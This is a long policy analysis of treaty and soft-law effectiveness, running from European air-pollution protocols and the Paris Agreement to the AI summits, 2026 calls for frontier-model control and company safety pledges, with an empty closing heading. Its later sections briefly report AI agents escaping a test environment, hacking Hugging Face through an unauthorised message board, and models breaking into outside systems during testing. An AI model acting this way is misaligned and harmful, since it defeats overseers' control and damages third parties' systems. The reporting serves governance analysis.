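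Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that much of the effect comes from the negotiations, because officials meet, campaigners take part and newspapers pay attention. A summit declaration can also bring all of this about. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties just as they were changing policy for other reasons.

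### Acid rain and the Sofia Protocol

Research on a single treaty can separate some of these explanations. In the 1960s scientists began to link acid damage in Scandinavian lakes to sulphur emissions from continental Europe. Governments in Europe and North America signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979 and later added protocols on particular pollutants. The 1988 Sofia Protocol required each party to freeze its emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from engines and power stations, at the 1987 level by the end of 1994.

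By 1994 or the latest year with data, 19 of the protocol's 25 parties had met the target, and their combined emissions were 9% below the reference level. To find out how much of this the protocol caused, Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions among countries that joined with the change among those that stayed out. If emissions fell by 12% in the first group and 5% in the second, the estimated effect of the agreement is the remaining 7 percentage points. Because the method compares only changes, permanent differences between countries don't affect the estimate.

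Bratberg and colleagues studied 25 European countries from 1980 to 1996. All had ratified the 1979 convention, and 18 had also ratified the Sofia Protocol by the end of 1994. The other seven could have joined but had not. Emissions in the 18 fell about 2.4% a year faster than they would have without the protocol, which adds up to roughly 11% over five years.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the agreement. Selection can break this assumption. If the joining countries' emissions were already falling one point a year faster, a five-point gap would open in five years even if the protocol had no effect.

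Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tried to remove this bias with synthetic controls. She compared each party with a weighted mixture of countries that had not ratified, choosing the weights so that the mixture's emissions, and the main factors behind them, had closely followed the party's own before the agreement. Her data covered the whole world from 1970 to 2008, except Germany and the successor states of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where political collapse had distorted the figures. The table shows how far the parties' emissions had fallen below those of their synthetic controls.

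| Protocol | Pollutant | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulphur dioxide | 23% | 22% |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | 11% | 18% |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | 15% | 20% |

These are large effects for treaties without sanctions, and Isaksen contrasts them with the prediction of much economic theory that free-riding will make such agreements useless. But the Helsinki result depends heavily on the starting date. Isaksen counted from 1980, the protocol's baseline year. When she counted from 1987, the year it entered into force, the effect was small and no longer statistically significant. She thinks governments acted early because they expected the rules, but she also mentions that countries with falling emissions may have been more willing to ratify.

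A twin made of countries such as Australia and Japan leaves another problem. Many parties to the protocols were members of the European Union, which had its own pollution laws. If a party cut its emissions because of the EU's rules, the cut would appear in the comparison as an effect of the protocol.

| | Joined the protocol | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| EU members | 10 countries, emissions down 14% | 2 countries, down 12% |
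| Other countries | 5 countries, down 3% | 5 countries, down 2% |

The average fall is 10.3% among the countries that joined the protocol and 4.9% among those that stayed out, so a simple comparison suggests an effect of 5.5 points. But the protocol made a difference of only 2 points within the EU and 1 point outside it. Most of the apparent effect arises because EU members make up a large share of the countries that joined.

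Tveit and Tørstad (2023), in *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, used difference-in-differences to compare the Sofia Protocol with an EU directive, a law that member states must put into effect at home. They found that the directive reduced emissions more, and that the protocol's apparent effect was due to the overlapping EU rules. They think the EU's power to enforce its law is a likely reason. The European Commission can take a government that ignores a directive to court, and the court can fine it.

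Tveit and Tørstad call the protocol "soft" and the directive "hard", but both are legally binding. The protocol is a treaty with a binding target, and it is soft only in its enforcement, because it has no sanctions and leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or any other method they agree on. The study therefore supports the meta-analysis's conclusion that enforcement matters more than legal obligation. It provides no evidence that a voluntary pledge would have done worse than the protocol.

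The European Environment Agency, which used a different method and studied a later period, also credits EU law. It attributes most of the fall in emissions from large combustion plants between 2004 and 2015 to the directive on those plants. Differences between member states, which were striking in 2004, also shrank.

Corcaci's *Not just carrots and sticks* analysed more than 20 major environmental cases and concluded that sanctions and cooperative help with compliance both work, but only under specific conditions. Courts and committees improved results by acting as go-betweens. That role requires delegating some authority to them, which most AI agreements do not do.

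### Ambitious targets in soft-law bodies

A voluntary body can be a better place than a binding one to set a demanding target. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared voluntary and binding institutions working on the same three problems: North Sea pollution, cross-border air pollution and fisheries subsidies. In these cases, governments agreed on ambitious norms more easily in the voluntary institutions.

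Skjærseth and colleagues found that the freedom to choose who takes part and which sectors to cover was a more important advantage of non-binding declarations than the two usually cited, which are that they need no ratification and that governments worry less about the cost of keeping them. For example, when the Sofia Protocol on air pollution required only a freeze on nitrogen oxide emissions, twelve European countries signed a separate, non-binding declaration promising to cut them by about 30%. They did not have to persuade the less willing parties first.

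Ministers from the countries around the North Sea used the same freedom in 1987, when they promised to halve the nutrients and toxic substances reaching the sea between 1985 and 1995. Most of the countries roughly met the target for phosphorus, much of which sewage works could remove, but they missed it for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms.

An ambitious voluntary target also puts pressure on reluctant governments when negotiations on binding rules begin. Skjærseth and colleagues found that this pressure depends on how much the public and politicians care, and on reasonable agreement about the risks and the possible remedies. Experts disagree about how great the dangers of frontier AI are and which measures would reduce them, so a group of committed governments that adopted strict testing rules might put less pressure on the others than the North Sea ministers did.

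Binding bodies then added thoroughness, because governments negotiate and prepare legally binding rules with more care. Such rules are therefore more likely to change conduct, unless governments weakened the targets during negotiations. Those negotiations can be slow. WTO members began negotiating binding limits on fisheries subsidies in 2001, but the resulting agreement entered into force only in September 2025 and left many of the subsidies that encourage overfishing for later talks.

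A treaty can also protect a government that acts on it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the tobacco control treaty, describes how Uruguay relied on the treaty to defend its tobacco laws before a tribunal. A voluntary text would have given it a weaker argument. A country that restricted AI models could face similar claims from the companies affected. The article also notes two drawbacks of treaties: negotiations may fail or produce an unworkable text, and the benefits come late.

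Skjærseth and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of binding institutions to intrusive verification and review, and note that governments can create these in soft-law bodies too. Governments could therefore agree on strong inspection of AI without waiting for a treaty, if they want it. The evidence comes from tracing three cases, so it is better at showing how soft and hard law interact than at measuring how much each contributed.

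### Norway and the Arctic Council

*Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* (Soltvedt, 2017) examines what officials in one country did with six recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight Arctic states whose recommendations are not legally binding. Three came from the council's 2004 climate assessment and three from its 2009 shipping assessment.

Soltvedt used interviews and official documents, and counted a recommendation as implemented only if it had led to new administrative measures or spending. This is a stricter test than compliance, because a country can comply with a recommendation by accident. She also judged how precise each recommendation was and whether carrying it out involved political conflict or high costs.

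| Recommendation | Precise | Conflict or high cost | New measures in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Arctic residents adapt to climate change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manage ecosystems and reduce climate risks | No | No | Yes |
| Develop the Arctic sustainably | No | Yes | No |
| Reduce air emissions from ships | No | No | Yes |
| Build a system to track Arctic shipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survey indigenous use of the sea | No | Yes | No |

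Norway acted on every recommendation except the two that involved conflicting interests. These were about the balance between industry and conservation, and the fishing rights of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. When the council recommended a survey of indigenous sea use, officials replied that a Norwegian committee had already investigated the matter in 2008. The Saami Council disagreed and pursued the idea through an Arctic Council working group until it ran out of resources.

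Vague wording did not prevent action where interests agreed, and sometimes helped. The recommendation on ship emissions did not mention heavy fuel oil, which the Arctic states disagreed about banning. Norway, which had already banned the fuel in nature reserves on part of Svalbard, used the vague text to promote a wider ban. Where interests clashed, officials used the vagueness as an excuse to do nothing. Reporting to the council kept the shipping recommendations on the agenda but did not overcome conflict.

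Shipping shows selection within a single country, because Norway was ahead of its neighbours and implementation largely meant persuading them to adopt its standards. The climate assessment is a better example of influence, since adaptation had received little attention in Norway before work on the assessment began. Soltvedt studied six cases from one cooperative government, so the results can show how the process works but not how often other states would act in the same way.

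Binding rules seem to make countries' responses more alike. *Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* compares the two countries' treatment of nature reserves. Both countries responded similarly to the binding regimes they shared. Non-binding regimes mainly strengthened what each country already favoured, conservation in Sweden and sustainable use by local communities in Norway. A general AI declaration could likewise be used to argue for strict testing in one country and faster adoption in another.

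### Bank capital, missile exports and climate pledges

Three better-known arrangements rely on different pressures to make up for weak legal force. None has a comparison group as good as those for air pollution, so they are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how much they achieve.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is money from owners that absorbs losses. The standard was non-binding, but more than 100 countries adopted it. Investors and foreign supervisors could use it to compare banks, so a country that ignored it risked making its banks less welcome abroad.

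This pressure weakens when a large market falls behind. The committee publishes grades for how well its members' rules match the standard, and in 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant". The grade carried no penalty, and the EU kept some of its departures from the standard. In 2017 the committee completed further reforms, which were eventually due in 2023. The United States missed that date, and Britain and the EU then postponed parts of the package, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage. AI regulators could face the same problem if strict testing delayed their own companies' products while foreign rivals went ahead.

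The Missile Technology Control Regime relies on a small number of suppliers. Seven industrial countries announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Under its non-binding guidelines, members normally refuse to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They tell one another about refusals so that one member does not make a sale another has turned down. Each member gives up some business but avoids arming a possible enemy. A refusal is effective as long as nobody else sells the same thing.

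North Korea, which never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. It is hard to tell whether the regime caused its members' restraint, because countries that join a group for refusing sales were probably already reluctant to make them. In 2020 the United States announced that it would apply looser rules to large, slower-flying drones after it had failed to get the guidelines changed. This is another open breach of the kind that Guzman and Meyer describe as a proposal for a new rule.

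*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Wassenaar Arrangement as one model for restricting the computing power used to train AI. The arrangement's 42 members coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. It is non-binding, but members change its control lists by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several members have put similar controls on advanced chip technology into national law without waiting for consensus.

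The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty that requires each party to submit a new national target every five years, but does not legally require any party to achieve its target. Under this system, called pledge and review, the pressure on countries comes from publicity. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* explains that negotiators thought the United States would not join if targets were binding, and that China would not join without the United States. The EU, small island states and many African countries had argued for binding targets.

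The Paris Agreement's compromise of leaving emissions targets non-binding brought the United States in but did not keep it there. The country left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. These departures do not show that binding targets would have been better, because the United States might never have joined an agreement that included them.

The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the policies then in place would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully delivering the pledges made under the Paris Agreement would lead to 2.3–2.5°C. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

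The gap between current policies and 1.5°C is therefore 1.3 degrees. Of that, 0.3–0.5 degrees comes from governments not adopting policies strong enough to meet their own pledges, and the remaining 0.8–1.0 comes from pledges that are too small. A court that could force every government to keep its pledge would close about a quarter to two fifths of the gap, but governments that expected such a court might have pledged less.

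It is also unclear how much the Paris Agreement has achieved. Projected warming has fallen by several tenths of a degree in ten years, from the 3–3.5°C that the UN Environment Programme says was projected when governments adopted the agreement. Over the same period, solar panels and batteries became far cheaper, which gave governments and companies reasons to cut emissions regardless of the agreement.

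## Summit declarations and the trade between membership and content

The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement gave up binding targets so that the United States would join. Diplomats who draft AI summit declarations face a similar choice, but because these declarations are non-binding, they bargain over wording instead. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask for a weaker one, and the host has to decide whether to make the change to get that government's signature.

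### How a signature changes a text

Governments normally adopt summit declarations by consensus, so a declaration contains only what the least willing signatory will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

In the invented example below, a text can have any strength from 0 (a polite greeting) to 10 (a promise to hold back dangerous models).

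| Government | Leading developers at home | Weakest text it would sign | Strongest text it would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 9 |
| B | No | 4 | 8 |
| C | No | 0 | 6 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| E | Yes | 0 | 2 |

A, B and C can agree on a text of strength 6, but no developer's home government would have signed it. If the host also wants D, the text has to drop to 3, and B leaves because it sees no point in signing something so weak. Adding E lowers the strength to 2. The widest declaration available therefore has four signatories (A, C, D and E) and very little content.

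Including reluctant governments, usually those that host leading developers, weakens a text. If ten more governments like A joined the first three, the wording could stay at 6, because a larger number of signatories does not by itself weaken it.

Diplomats can ease the trade between membership and content by using wording that governments can interpret differently, or by using weaker verbs. A government that "notes" a plan has accepted less than one that "commits" to it. Diplomats can also write separate texts for groups of different sizes, as twelve European countries did when they promised deeper cuts in nitrogen oxides than the Sofia Protocol required.

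### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They cited both deliberate misuse and systems that people fail to control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

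The declaration still fits the trade between membership and content, because its promises were much weaker than its warning. The signatories were a wide group, and they found it easier to agree on strong language about the danger than on what anyone had to do about it. They resolved to cooperate, to identify risks that concerned them all, and to build their own policies while "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans, but no government promised to test or restrict a model.

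A smaller group at the same summit went further on testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records a meeting of ten countries and the EU, without China, where leaders and AI companies discussed bringing governments and developers together on testing.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of those same ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration that described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed it, though they had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

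The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped people outside government to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was probably the easiest plan to check in the main government texts from the four summits, because it had a definite subject and a date.

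The larger Seoul group signed the more specific text, which fits the point that who signs matters more than how many sign. China's absence may have made the ministers' wording easier to agree on, but the published texts do not show what China would have objected to.

The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped the subject of thresholds. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed its statement on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). They called for AI that was "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". In the paragraph on trust and safety, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised further work on transparency and the accuracy of information, but did not mention thresholds.

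*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, complained that the summit had "pivoted to boosterism" and described deep fractures between governments. The declaration's wording was already mild before any last-minute bargaining. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened, and Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, was already objecting that it contained "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI. Either the hosts, France and India, had not wanted such a passage, or earlier consultations had removed it.

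The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite stated reasons. The American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* took this as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. If so, Britain behaved like government B in the example, and a weak text lost the hosts a signature. But a government that simply wanted to stay close to Washington would also have refused, so Britain's stated reason is not conclusive.

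India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and its statement drew far more signatories. The statement came out a day late because the organisers wanted as many signatories as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. Initially, 86 countries and two organisations endorsed it. The organisations were the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development, according to the list in Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). Later endorsements brought the total to 91, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026).

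The New Delhi signatories made no concrete commitment to regulate AI. In the text printed in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations* (2026), they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and promised cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". They took note of a charter on wider access to AI and a platform for spreading successful uses, and recognised a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. All three are voluntary. Millennium Post lists a network of scientific institutions and a guide to retraining workers among the other results.

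At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks, but by New Delhi they wrote only that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

| Text | Governments | US | China | Description of the danger | Promised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research and another summit |
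| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks" | Proposals on thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries on the day | No | Yes | Risks to "information integrity" | Further work on transparency |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary platforms and guidance |

The number of signatories accounts for at most part of this change. Each host also chose its own theme, with Britain calling its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. India wanted to speak for developing countries that worry more about being left without AI than about its most extreme dangers. The American position changed too, as President Biden's administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and President Trump's refused to sign the Paris one three weeks after taking office. The series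 is consistent with a trade between membership and content, but four summits with several causes at work do not prove it.

### The call of the 22 leaders

The texts governments wrote in the autumn of 2026 allow a closer comparison, because they were written within a few months of each other, when governments were similarly alarmed. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

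On 21 September the leaders gathered by Finland and Norway responded with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 names represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. They made three demands:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
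2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body proposed by Norway and Finland to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments had not asked for anything comparable in the summit texts.

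The call makes much stronger demands than the New Delhi declaration, but hardly stronger promises. Its signatories address their demands to companies, governments in general and the UN's members. None of them promises to pass a law, although only a government can make testing mandatory, and even the institution is only something to "explore". Most of the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies, and it is easier for a government to sign a strong text of that kind than one that binds its own leading companies. The EU is a partial exception, since its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them if they want to sell in Europe.

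None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the call at its launch. France's absence surprised the French press, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put it in the headline. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate. He argued that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing their existing laws and making developers liable. His objection applies much more to the third demand than to the others.

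France wrote its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video, and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but their countries did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

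With so few governments signing, the wording became stronger. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a shared public collection of them. ABC Color reports that the governments also intend to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

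The signatories promise strict compliance only with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so the promise requires nothing where those authorities have set or recognised none. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The version published by the Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the matters on which governments urgently need results, but the version published by Canada does not. The difference may be a clerical error, but reluctant governments also tend to remove words like "verification".

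The number of countries fell from 86 to 20 to six as the promises became firmer, which looks like a trade of membership for content. The drop from 20 to six also partly reflects attendance. Germany, Australia, Singapore and most of the other countries behind the September call were not on the list of governments at the Paris meeting, so their missing signatures are not evidence that they objected to the wording of the French text. That text remains open for others to join.

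### What Washington, Beijing and the UN want

The American government signs declarations that don't constrain it and opposes any that might lead to an outside authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government then endorsed the summit's declaration. The endorsement was consistent with his statement because nothing in the text would have constrained the United States. America and India also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

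Kratsios repeated the point at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, warning that international dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". France, which held the council's presidency, had called the meeting, the council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise in computer attacks, biology and chemistry, and so falls within the council's responsibility for peace. The forum matters because the council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members, including the United States, can veto them.

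China took the opposite position to the United States at that meeting, according to the Center. Since October 2023 the Chinese government has asked for talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries. But it did not endorse the September call, which also proposes an institution. The call is mostly about testing companies' models and verifying the results, which would open Chinese laboratories to outsiders. China's proposals give more weight to equal rights and equal access for all states, and a UN body built on them could constrain the United States without requiring much of China. China's support for global rules is therefore weaker evidence that it would accept inspection than it may seem.

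UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more than either power. He told the General Assembly that governments should work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also welcomed the call by Finland and Norway and repeated their request for an institution, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. A secretary-general can propose these measures but cannot make states agree to them. AI is getting more attention, though, coming up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that week's debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

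### What outlasts the summits

Summit texts have led to regular work even where they contain no rules. At Bletchley, governments backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The Seoul ministers welcomed its interim version and asked for the full report before the Paris summit. The report has continued since, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration also led to a network of government testing institutes.

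The UN created the larger permanent bodies, with only encouragement from the summits. The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and the Assembly set up both in 2025.

The Assembly confirmed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over an American vote against. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on 21 September, according to WAM. The panel described how the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face. It had said something useful about a recent event about seven months after its members were confirmed. A brief takes far less work than a UN climate panel assessment, but the speed partly answers the worry that a UN science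 body would always be out of date. The panel can inform governments but cannot prescribe policy.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, so nobody has to gather signatures to make it universal. The trade-off is that it cannot set rules. The UN General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series, a separate event, in Geneva in 2027.

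### Is any commitment better than none?

Two people quoted in the AFP report on the New Delhi declaration disagreed about the value of such texts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". He wants countries to build on them until they have binding law. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the wide endorsement counted against it, especially because the United States had refused to sign in Paris, and concluded that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

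Kak's inference about content is sound. A government that openly opposes global rules signed the declaration within days of the summit, so the text cannot have contained much that threatened its companies. But wide membership is not in itself a sign of an industry agenda. The United States and China both signed a warning of catastrophe at Bletchley. Many of the 86 governments had their own reasons to like the New Delhi text, even if it also suited the industry, because it dealt at length with access to computing power, skills and research that their countries lack.

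Russell is right that voluntary texts sometimes lead to firmer ones. The North Sea ministers' 1987 promise put pressure on governments in later, binding negotiations, but it included a numerical target and a deadline. The AI summits produced something similar in Seoul, a plan for proposals on thresholds, but at the next summit governments merely noted earlier commitments. Each new host could start again with a different subject, so governments did not have to build on the best earlier text.

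His argument therefore holds better for the September call than for the New Delhi declaration. The call names testing, access for evaluators and incident reports, all of which a legislature could write into a statute, while the declaration contains much less on safety that lawmakers could use. If the governments that meet in Geneva in 2027 take up the thresholds they left unfinished in 2024, Russell will have a good example of a weak promise that lasted long enough to be strengthened. Kak's reading will be hard to dispute if they instead choose a new theme and again measure success by the number of signatures.

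## Safety pledges by AI companies and how well they are kept

Governments let their Seoul plan for shared danger thresholds lapse, but the companies at that summit had separately promised to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Such pledges address the risk more directly than a government declaration does, because companies train and release the models. They are also easier to check, since outsiders can count the published frameworks, read them, and sometimes find out whether a company followed its own.

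### How a pledge could change what a company does

Because no court enforces a pledge, it depends on public evidence and outside pressure. A company makes a public promise and later publishes evidence of what it has done. Outsiders compare the evidence with the promise and score the company. Customers, employees, investors and governments then treat the company better or worse because of its score.

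Suppose that keeping the promise costs the company *c*, that outsiders would notice a breach with probability *q*, and that a breach they noticed would cost the company *L* in lost business, departing staff and official attention. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

c < qL.

As a hypothetical example, if a delay for safety tests would cost a company $200 million and being caught breaking its pledge would cost $1 billion, the company keeps its word when the chance of being caught is above 20%. If being caught would cost only $300 million, the chance has to be above 67%. Companies also want to avoid causing a disaster, but a pledge gives them more reason to be careful only if it raises the chance or the cost of being caught.

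The chain can break at any point. A vague promise lowers *q*, because nobody can show that a company skipped "appropriate" tests. The company also writes the evidence itself and knows far more than its readers, so outsiders who score its documents may reward good writing rather than good conduct. *L* shrinks if every rival behaves just as badly, because customers then have no better alternative. As in the repeated games described earlier, the prospect of later punishment also restrains a company less if it expects to win a lasting lead first.

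Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled a database of 634 voluntary, or "soft-law", AI programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% of them, roughly 190, publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The share with real enforcement must be smaller, because these mechanisms include internal committees and procedures. Governments wrote more than a third of the programmes, so the 30% figure does not describe companies alone, and it predates every pledge on frontier models.

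### What companies promised between 2023 and 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in 2024, making 16. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI to help with society's greatest problems. The text contained no deadlines and named no one to judge whether companies kept the commitments.

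The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are narrower and more exact. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and assess how close its models were to them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Companies also promised to be publicly transparent about this, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 20 signatories, including some added in February 2025, a few days before the deadline.

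The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers to take, including managing risks throughout a model's life and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. A company answers a long questionnaire about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The OECD does not grade the answers or check whether they are true, so the pledges get little review. In the laboratory experiments on climate pledges, grading at the end, after people had contributed, raised contributions the most.

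### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight days after Finland and Norway launched their call for mandatory testing, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is here simply the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. As Infosecurity Magazine summarises the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

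1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
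4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The Associated Press also reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

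The Accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit (2026) noted that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal commentary, adds that no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance and there is no government certification. Gutierrez and Marchant sort the mechanisms in their database by whether the resources behind them are inside or outside the organisation, and by whether they are roles for people or "levers" such as committees and indicators. Under this scheme, the Accord has internal levers (the controls and the board committee), an internal role (the checking team) and an external role (the auditor). It has no external lever, so outsiders have nothing they can use if the auditor's report is bad.

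In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not make a model safe enough, but nobody was required to check that they did. The Accord provides an auditor but sets neither thresholds nor a point at which a company must stop, and under the four layers the auditor's findings go to the board and not to the public. Even without an outside standard, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules. All six signatories have published safety frameworks that auditors could use for this, provided the companies do not rewrite them before the audit.

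### What has happened under the Accord

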